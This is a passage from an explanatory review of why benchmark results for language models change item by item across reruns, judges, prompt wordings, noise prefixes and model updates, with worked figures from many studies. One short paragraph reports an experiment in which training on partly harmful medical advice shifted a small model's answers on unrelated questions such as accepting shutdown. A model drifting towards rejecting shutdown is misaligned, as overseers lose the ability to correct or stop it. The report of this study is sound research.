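The outer columns combine results from different runs item by item, and Mixtral never scored as low as 3% or as high as 75% in a single run. On multiple-choice tests, guessing also raises the figures in the right-hand column. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in ten tries, so Mixtral's 75% is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

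GPT-4o always solved 44 of the 100 mathematics questions, sometimes solved 44, and never solved 12. Its TARa@10 was 50%, because it gave the same answer in every run on the 44 questions it always solved and on six it always got wrong. On the other six it never solved, its wrong answer changed between runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much higher TARa@10 of 89%, largely because it kept making the same mistakes. Of its 89 stable answers, 55 were wrong.

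The relevant score depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures benefits from any problem the model solves at least once. Someone who acts on the first answer without checking it may care more about the problems the model solves every time.

### Coding agents

An agent is a model that works through a task by running commands and reading the results. Its output is long, and one early difference can change which commands it runs and what it reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to resolve. The runs used three models, each paired with two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. Each pair took the whole test ten times at each of two temperatures.

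The best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If the tasks are independent, that implies churn of about 22% between two runs of the same agent, far more than in the Llama reruns.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimated pass@5 and pass^5 from every possible group of five among the ten runs. If an agent solves a task in seven of the ten runs, 21 of the 252 groups consist entirely of successes, so the task counts as 8% towards pass^5. Every group contains at least one success, so the task counts fully towards pass@5. DeepSWE-preview, a mid-sized coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run with one of the scaffolds. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Devstral-2, a larger model, averaged 63.5% with the other scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

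Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between scores. It did delay the first difference between two runs, from about the fifth token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview with the second scaffold, but it also lowered that agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

One pair of runs at temperature zero shows how a trivial difference can change the result. The task was to change how Django, a web-programming framework, handles lists that span several pages. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the relevant code, and the other with a plan to check the Django source. The first run searched a single file and later inserted new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

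A new agent that beats an old one by two points in a single run may therefore be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

### When the scorer changes its marks

A scorer can cause item-level changes even if the model's answers stay the same. If the scorer is a language model, its output varies for the same reasons as any other model's.

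In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested a judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers to 500 mathematics and programming prompts three times on one day, at temperature zero and with a dated model version. Each prompt ended as a win, a tie or a loss. The total scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so any two runs differed by 0.5 to 1.2 points. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs. Between the first and second runs, 56 prompts moved towards the model under test and 49 towards its rival.

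Most of the changes were on close contests. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts where a separate run had rated the two answers equal, compared with about 5% where the judge had strongly preferred one answer. On a crowded leaderboard, even the small movements in the total would have placed the same answers 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

Yorke also tried judges that returned a verdict without written reasoning, and rerunning them changed only 2 to 7% of outcomes. This fits the link between longer outputs and greater divergence. Consistency doesn't make their verdicts better, and one of these judges returned ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the standard judge.

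*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two smaller judges compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. About three in ten questions had no minority verdicts, and a similar share had more than 20%. If 14% of the verdicts on a question are in the minority, two runs will disagree on it about 24% of the time.

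These figures probably overstate ordinary rerun noise. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, set the temperature to 1 and shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge's preference for whichever answer came first would also count as inconsistency. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Majority voting also helped. On average, 11 verdicts per question were enough to match the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability.

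A fixed scoring rule always gives the same text the same mark, but two reasonable rules can produce very different scores. For example, a rule that accepts a number only after a special marker will fail a response that ends with the right number in an ordinary sentence. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that changing the rule for extracting answers raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.232 to 0.566, even though the model's output was identical.

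These changes showed up in the total score because most went in the same direction. At least 33.4% of the items must have changed their marks. The result comes from one small model on one task, and Singh describes the study as exploratory. But scoring rules were not the only source of churn. Across five changes to the evaluation settings, churn on the unchanged model was 0.84 to 1.59 times the average churn from replacing it with a compressed version. Anyone comparing item-level results from two laboratories should therefore first check that both used the same settings. If the laboratories kept the full responses, rescoring them all with one fixed rule removes any churn that came from the scoring.

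## Changing the prompt

Most testers use one prompt for a benchmark, although many others could present the same questions equally well. When researchers try several prompts, some items change between correct and incorrect, much as they do in reruns. To show that the new wording caused the changes, a study has to rule out the scoring rule and ordinary rerun noise, and published studies vary considerably in how well they do this.

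### Formatting and the scoring objection

Early work looked at total scores and found that trivial changes to a prompt could change them substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing, capitalization, punctuation and the symbols that number the options. For example, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:". On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats each, the median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap they report was 76 points, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

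A gap that large allows few offsetting changes. At least 76% of the items must have changed in one direction, and the two accuracies allow at most 12% to have changed in the other. A gap of 7.5 points allows far more offsetting changes. Formatting could also reverse a comparison between models. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model led the other by at least two points in one format, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least two points in another.

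Sclar and colleagues scored most answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave the listed options. The gaps were wider when they checked whether the output began with the expected answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, object that such rigid rules exaggerate the problem, because a model may give the right answer in a form the rule misses. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and had a second language model judge whether each response matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was about half a point when the second model judged the answers.

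A fixed rule can do as well as the judge if it is flexible enough. Hua and colleagues graded a set of mathematics problems with software that recognizes equivalent expressions, and the scores were about as steady as with the judge.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows how probability scoring can go wrong on a single item. The paper rewords the answer options but leaves the question unchanged. A small model gave the correct option, "Talc is softer than diamonds", a score of −18.5, too low to be selected. The model selected the option when it was reworded as "Diamond is harder than talc", which scored −10.5. Other items went from right to wrong because the model had selected the correct option for its familiar phrasing. Rewording did not uniformly improve accuracy.

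The scoring objection explains much of the movement in total scores, but results on single items still change after the scoring is fixed. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same mark under every template. The share was 86% for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but the ARC-Challenge figure also means that seven of the 50 questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the model's total score hardly moved.

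An item has more chances to change across twelve templates than between two, so churn between any two templates must be lower. Its upper limit can be calculated from Fleiss's kappa, the paper's agreement statistic. Kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is at most 50% for right-or-wrong marks. On ARC-Challenge, kappa was 0.77, so two templates disagreed on at most 23% of that 50%, or about 12% of questions. The limit for GPQA is about 16%. Some of this disagreement is presumably rerun noise, but the paper reports no repeated runs of the same template that would measure it.

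### Thousands of prompts for one item

A dozen templates cover only a few of the possible prompts. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, varies five features in combination: the wording of the instruction, the symbols that number the options, the separators between options, the order of the options, and whether the prompt includes solved examples. This gives more than 6,500 prompts for each of 7,800 items. The public dataset holds about 250 million responses from open models with one to eight billion parameters and took around 5,000 GPU hours to produce.

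For each item, the data give the share of prompts under which a model answers correctly. Some items were answered correctly under every prompt and others under none. If the share is *s*, the model gets the item right under one of two randomly chosen prompts and wrong under the other with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), the same formula as for two reruns. Anyone can therefore use the dataset to estimate how much churn an arbitrary choice of prompt produces, at least for small models on multiple-choice questions.

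Some prompts in the collection are not neutral variations. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense with four options per item, one model's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99%. Random guessing would give 25%, so ignorance cannot explain a score of 1%. The order of the options may account for the range. One order always puts the correct answer first, so a model that favours the first position would score very high under it and very low under an order that always puts the correct answer elsewhere.

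Including solved examples in the prompt consistently reduced the variation, but Habba and colleagues still found gaps of more than 20 points even with these examples. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides another public dataset, which pairs prompts with slightly altered versions. The task is to predict which versions will work. The paper reports that language models can write such variations but cannot tell which are the most effective.

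### Paraphrased questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models at temperature zero, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen 3. All are well behind today's best models. They used four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH-500 consist of mathematics problems. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, SimpleQA with short questions that have a single answer and TruthfulQA with questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions.

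GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The researchers discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two implied each other.

Average accuracy over all wordings usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual questions were less stable, with a model's answers receiving conflicting labels across wordings on up to 47% of them. That maximum, from the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K, is only a rough figure, because a more detailed table in the paper implies 65% for the same case. The share of questions with conflicting labels also grows with the number of wordings, so it isn't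 comparable with churn between two conditions. GPT-4.1 solved 86% of TruthfulQA questions under at least one wording and 59% under all of them.

A second measure, the mismatch rate, is closer to measuring churn. It is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across all wordings. It reached 23%, but on the two factual tests it can include changes that aren't churn. The labels on those tests are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a model that replaces a wrong answer with "I don't know" adds to the mismatch rate without changing its accuracy or churn.

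GPT-3.5's results on SimpleQA show the difference between churn and the mismatch rate. Its accuracy was 9.1% on the original wordings and 6.8% by majority label. Churn cannot exceed the sum of the two, 15.9%, yet the mismatch rate was 21.8%. The paper also reports how often correct answers became incorrect and incorrect ones became correct, so churn can be calculated. GPT-3.5 lost 41.5% of the 9.1% it had answered correctly and gained 1.6% of the other 90.9%, so churn was about 5.2%. The same calculation works for the other models.

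| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority label | Mismatch rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

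Faghih and colleagues point to the third row as their most striking case, because the mismatch rate was 23.1% while accuracy did not change. About half of that mismatch was churn, with equal gains and losses. The rest still matters to users, who would probably much rather read "I don't know" than a confident falsehood, but it doesn't show whether a steady accuracy hides an exchange of items. On the mathematics tests every label is right or wrong, so mismatch and churn are the same. Of the 144 MATH-500 problems given to GPT-4o, seven went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right.

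Comparing the original label with the majority label can understate or overstate the effect of swapping one wording for another. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's original label differed from the majority on 3.1% of questions, but two wordings picked at random differed on about 8%. On MATH-500, GPT-4o's original label differed from the majority on 9.7% of problems, but two random wordings differed on only about 5%. If the original were just one more wording, it would agree with the majority more often than two random wordings agree with each other, so the MATH-500 originals must differ from the paraphrases as a group. This may be because the single model that wrote all the paraphrases gave them a common style.

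### Whether the paraphrases mean the same thing

If a paraphrase changes the question, even a perfectly consistent model will change its answer. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, and they agreed with the automatic filter on 92% of pairs from GSM8K and 98% from TruthfulQA. An error rate of several percent hardly matters for a weak model whose answers change on 15% of items, but it could matter a lot for a strong model whose answers change on 3%.

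Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, in which GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase. The mismatch rate stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers correctly conclude that the overall pattern holds, but faulty paraphrases probably caused a third to a half of the original mismatches in the two stronger models.

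The average scores support the same conclusion. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower when averaged across wordings than on the original wording, while accuracy by majority label fell much less or rose. A few broken paraphrases spread across many questions would produce this pattern, because each one lowers the average without changing the majority label.

Memorization is another possible cause of losses, since these benchmarks are public and models may have seen the original wordings during training. A model that had only memorized those wordings would lose items under paraphrase and gain none. The paper argues that memorization therefore can't be the whole explanation, because there were also many gains. But rerun noise also produces gains, so some of the losses could still come from memorization.

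The study does not control for that noise. It assumes that only the wording can change the results at temperature zero, but results can vary even then. The open models also ran on a shared cluster with three types of GPU, which can add to the noise.

Larger models were more consistent, and long reasoning often helped. For Qwen 3 1.7B, reasoning lowered churn from 11.4% to 7.2% on GSM8K and from 11.9% to 1.6% on MATH-500. It made little difference on SimpleQA, perhaps because working through a question doesn't supply a missing fact. The 32-billion-parameter version's churn there was about 2% with or without reasoning.

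Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model that answers a question correctly under some wording has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. They tried to recover that knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering. On part of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so at least in this case, the gain looks more like extra guessing than better recall.

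### Meaningless text before the question

Models now often work with long inputs full of logs, search results and earlier conversation, much of it irrelevant to the task. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, isolated the effect of such material by placing nonsense before benchmark questions. They generated strings of three to eight random letters, removed any that resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They left the wording of each question unchanged, so no paraphrase could distort it.

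They ran eight models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, at a temperature of 1. A language model graded the responses. They turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting for models that did not allow turning it off.

Let *pᵢ* be the success probability of item *i* without added text, and *qᵢ* its average success probability over the ten texts. The change in accuracy is the average of *qᵢ* − *pᵢ*, in which gains and losses cancel. The paper's first measure, Instability, ignores the direction of each shift:

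Instability = Σ |*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*| / *N*.

The second, Worst-tail Degradation, is the average fall in success probability among the tenth of items that the added text hurts most.

Suppose the text lowers the success probability of five items out of 100 from 0.9 to 0.3, raises five others from 0.3 to 0.9, and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy stays the same. Instability is 10 × 0.6 / 100, or 6%. The worst tenth is the five harmed items and five unchanged ones, so Worst-tail Degradation is 30%. Neither figure measures churn. An item whose success probability stays at 0.5 adds nothing to Instability, however often its result changes between runs. Excess churn, which squares the shifts, would be 3.6% here.

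Both measures need a correction, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a model has a 50% chance on an item with or without the text, the two observed shares will typically differ by about 13 points. Taking absolute values counts these chance differences as instability, and selecting the worst tenth favors items where they are largest. To estimate this noise floor, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang repeatedly drew two sets of results from the runs without added text and calculated the measures as if one set had come from runs with it. They then subtracted the average of these values from the raw measures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw Instability was 4.6% and the floor was 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%.

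The correction probably subtracts too much. The floor is calculated as if no item had a real shift, but noise inflates the absolute shift mainly on items with little or no real shift. As a check, the researchers selected the worst items using half of the runs and measured their decline in the other half. This gave a Worst-tail Degradation of 12.0% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 10.0% from the main method.

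| Model and test | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 points | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 points | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 points | 11.3% | 53.2% |
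| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 points | 13.6% | 21.5% |

Across the four tests, GPT-5.5's accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, and its Instability was at most 4.9%. The clearest case of gains and losses cancelling out is GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy did not change but the success probability on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by about 20 points.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest Instability in the study, 13.6% on GPQA, but the nonsense also raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, so the change was visible in the total score. Mistral Large 3 had the highest Worst-tail Degradation, 53.2% on GPQA. That figure is imprecise because the worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions, but the model did almost as badly on the larger MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA samples.

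Because *qᵢ* is an average over ten texts, an item that some texts help and others hurt may show no shift. The effect of a single text could therefore be larger than these figures.

### Which questions move

The added text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' item-level shifts was 0.00. Noise can hide a real correlation, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang compared two halves of each model's own runs. The shifts in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model. They calculated that, even with this noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22. Benchmark designers therefore can't make a benchmark robust by finding the fragile questions once and removing them.

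Results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than results on clear ones. The model's uncertainty was a better predictor, since results tended to shift more on questions it had answered correctly in some runs but not others, though the correlation was only 0.21. Uncertainty did not predict whether changing the prompt would help or hurt.

The same questions did not always shift when the text changed, either. Web pages, random real words and earlier question-and-answer exchanges also produced instability, and the shifts they caused on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.37 on average. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect, but for GPT-5.4 the resulting shifts had almost no correlation with those from 10,000 tokens.

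One pair of GPT-5.4 responses shows how easily an answer can change when a model doesn't reason first. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without the added text, the model began with the wrong answer, 19, then worked out that the sum was 20 and corrected itself. With the added text, it also began with 19, but then stated that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer. Asked which vowel lacks a vertical line of symmetry, it chose Z without the text and correctly chose E with it. Each comparison uses one response per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1, so these examples illustrate the kinds of error but don't prove that the text caused them.

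Reasoning made the models much more stable. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step on MMLU-Pro, Instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and Worst-tail Degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable when reasoning went from off to low, but higher settings did not reliably improve stability further. Longer responses vary more in wording, but GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 81% to 88% with low reasoning, so there were presumably fewer uncertain items that it could get wrong when the prompt changed.

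The main figures therefore come from running these models in a weaker mode than many people would use for hard questions. The study also excluded questions that might trigger rules against abuse, such as those on biosafety and cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how unstable models are on those subjects.

A more accurate model can be less stable. The chat version of Gemma 4 12B answered 78.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, the older and easier test that MMLU-Pro is based on, compared with 58.5% for the base version. But its Worst-tail Degradation was also higher, at 40.7% compared with 24.5%.

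### Rewritten instructions

Developers also change prompts to improve them. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, GPT-5 rewrote the instructions for a smaller model in up to three rounds, after being shown which practice questions the smaller model had got right and wrong. One revision of the hearsay prompt replaced the sentence "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay" with a six-step legal procedure. The question stayed the same, but the new prompt added a lot of advice on how to answer it.

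The hearsay test, on which 17 of GPT-4o-mini's outcomes changed, was one of several tests. On the same 49 questions, GPT-4.1 mini had 13 changed outcomes but a net gain of only one correct answer. In the table, IFBench tests whether a response follows formatting and wording rules, and PUPA tests whether a model can remove personal details from a request and still get a useful answer.

| Test and model | Items | Gained | Lost | Net change |
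|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| MMLU, six subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

By chance alone, 54 changes would typically leave a net difference of about seven items, so the gain of eight on MMLU could easily be luck. The changes on IFBench and PUPA were too lopsided to be likely by chance, so the new instructions almost certainly helped on those two tests, where the total scores also rose.

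The researchers chose the returned prompts partly by their scores on small validation sets, which made the revisions look better than they were. For GPT-4.1 mini, the revised hearsay prompt raised accuracy on 25 validation questions from 76% to 96%, but on the 49 test questions it raised the number of correct answers by only one. GPT-5 had been given the model's results on the validation questions, and picking the prompt with the best of several noisy scores tends to favour one that scored well by luck.

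Each test result in the table comes from one run before the revision and one run after it. Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on IFBench with GPT-4o-mini, and the result changed on one of the 42 items, compared with ten when the prompt was revised. This suggests that the new instructions caused most of the changes there, although the two comparisons started from different original prompts. On a set of 30 competition problems, one run solved four and a second run with the same prompt solved three. Mitra and Mahmud don't report rerunning an unchanged prompt on the hearsay questions.

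A follow-up experiment makes it unlikely that the 17 changes on the hearsay test were a fluke. The researchers ran the revision process ten times from the same first draft. An average of 14.2 test items changed in the five runs where GPT-5 received a list of the items its last edit had gained and lost, compared with 17.2 in the five runs without the list. This difference is within run-to-run variation. Average test accuracy fell by more than five points in both groups.

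On the practice questions, the list seemed to make the edits less disruptive. An average of 3.1 of the 25 items changed per round with the list and 5.2 without it, and the net gain was about the same. This result was exploratory and came from one task, and the group with the list also received extra instructions.

### How much of the change the prompt explains

The three designs support different claims about cause.

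| Study | What changed | Responses per item | Control for rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Wording of the question | One per wording | None reported |
| Zhang, Koyejo and Yang | Nonsense before the question | 20 without it, 20 with it | Estimated and subtracted |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Instructions for the task | One per prompt | Small reruns on other tests |

The nonsense experiment gives the strongest evidence that the prompt itself changed the results, because it holds the question fixed and measures the noise. But it is unrealistic, since people seldom put 10,000 tokens of random letters in front of a question. Different kinds of text also affect only partly overlapping sets of questions, so the experiment can't identify which questions a real document would affect.

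The paraphrase study is closer to ordinary use, but how many of its changed results come from wording depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B's results changed on 10.6% of GSM8K questions. When Kübler and colleagues reran a Llama model of the same size or changed its hardware or serving software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of items changed. Even if step-by-step mathematics is noisier than their tests, wording probably explains much of the 10.6%. GPT-4.1's results changed on 2.0% of questions under the stricter filter, which rerun noise alone could plausibly explain.

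When a prompt introduces a new legal procedure, a model may follow it faithfully and miss an item it previously got right because the procedure is bad. That is a fault in the prompt, whereas a model that changes its answer after a harmless rewording is inconsistent. One run per prompt is not enough to distinguish either of these from chance.

Measuring the noise thoroughly takes many responses. At 40 per question, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang needed 20,000 responses for each model on a 500-question test. A control that needs fewer responses is to run the original prompt twice and compare the churn between those runs with the churn between the original and altered prompts. For the paraphrase study, this would have taken one more response per question.

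## Updating the model

Unlike rewording a prompt, updating a model changes its weights, the numbers that determine the probability of every token. An update can therefore change the model's probability of success on any item, including items unrelated to the update's purpose. Providers don't always announce updates.

### How further training loses correct answers

Each training step adjusts the weights to make a desired response more likely. The model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so the adjustment can also raise or lower its probability of answering an unrelated item correctly. Training doesn't measure these side effects unless the developer includes such items.

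In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted losses and gains item by item on 12 benchmarks, for almost 30 combinations of model and further training. Extra training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate losses across most subjects and few gains outside the specialty. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, caused substantial gains in mathematics and its highest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models generally lost less.

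A model may fail an item it passed before an update even though it can still produce the right answer. When Harmon and colleagues asked coding models ordinary questions, the models sometimes followed the answer with program code that contained further answers, which made it hard to identify the one to mark. Including solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Lucky guesses also inflate the count of losses. If a model guesses among *k* options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes on average *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one. With accuracy *a* before training, lucky guesses therefore make up (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) of all items. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the error rate after training, 1 − *b*, and subtract the result from the observed losses.

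The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows the same 60% of four-option items before and after training and guesses on the rest, so that it scores 70% both times. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% as the share of items that will go from right to wrong by chance. But the model guesses only on the 40% of items it doesn't know, and those guesses are wrong three times in four, so the true share is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The remaining 4.5% of items would be counted as forgotten, even though the model still knows every item it knew before.

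Side effects can also stay hidden until someone changes a setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and asked it unrelated questions, such as whether it would accept being shut down. With reasoning on, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. In an earlier trial covering seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly shifted but the overall score didn't move.

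### Early comparisons of hosted models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the models to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version wrote out no steps, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to four. It answered "not prime" almost every time, so it got nearly all of the 500 composites right but only about 12 of the 500 primes. The March version needed at least 340 correct primes to reach 84%, so GPT-4 lost at least 328 of them. A one-sided change like this shows up in a total score, but the June version would have scored almost 100% on a test of only composites.

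The medical results were less one-sided. On questions from the US licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. The corrections are likely, but these figures don't prove them, because the 12.2% includes changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4 could have made new errors on 4.2% to 8.2% of the questions and corrected old ones on zero to 4.0%. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

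Chen and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey to check how often its answers changed without an update. Answers differed between two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. They differed between the two versions on 27% of questions, so most of that difference came from the update.

The scoring rule could reverse the direction of a change. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's responses that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June version's responses passed.

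Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the labelling of comments as toxic or non-toxic, a task that many websites automate. They ran five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 with four prompts on two sets of texts, and treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update. Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised accuracy, the new model mislabelled at least one text that the old model had labelled correctly, though this is unsurprising in sets of 174 and 1,000 texts. The number of texts affected is more informative. With the most detailed prompt, one update raised accuracy on the larger set from 86.1% to 93.8% but reversed 1.8% of the predictions that had been correct, so about 15 texts went from right to wrong and 92 from wrong to right.

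The same update raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on the larger set and lowered it by 16.8 points on the smaller one. The update may have made the model less likely to call a text toxic, which could explain both changes. That shift would raise accuracy on the larger set, where only 41 of the 1,000 texts were toxic, and lower it on the smaller set, where 74 of the 174 were. Across all the updates, 90% of the losses on the smaller set were toxic texts, which fits this explanation.

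Ma and colleagues ran each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and in 63.8% of losses the model gave the same answer every time. An update can evidently reverse an answer that looked stable in reruns.

### Ten answers to each question

Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) asked each version every question ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, to separate real losses from unlucky runs. The study covered two updates, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. The 2,000 items came from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics.

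Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index to decide which items had changed. According to *Reliable and clinically significant change*, psychotherapy researchers introduced the idea in 1984 to judge whether a patient's score had moved by more than measurement error.

1. For each item and version, find the share of the ten answers that are correct.
2. Split the ten answers at random into two groups of five and measure how closely the items' shares in one group match those in the other. After 1,000 such splits and an adjustment for the smaller groups, this gives a reliability *r*, where 1 means perfect repeatability. It was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
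3. Multiply the standard deviation of the shares across items by √(1 − *r*). This gives the typical error of one share, reported as 0.058 and 0.062.
4. Combine the two errors: √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide each item's change by 0.085. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the item counts as reliably changed.

An item that goes from four correct answers out of ten to seven has an index of 0.3 / 0.085 = 3.5, so it counts as reliably improved. The calculated threshold is 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, but shares out of ten move in steps of 0.1, so the smallest change that counts is 0.2. It is also 0.2 for Qwen, where the calculated threshold is 0.107.

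| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items counted as improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items counted as worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Total counted as changed | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Median shift among changed items | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

Cacioli calls the total "churn", although it counts shifts in success probability rather than differences between two single runs. The items that changed in one family mostly differed from those that changed in the other. Among the items that could be compared, the two families' index values correlated at only 0.11.

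### Where the index goes wrong

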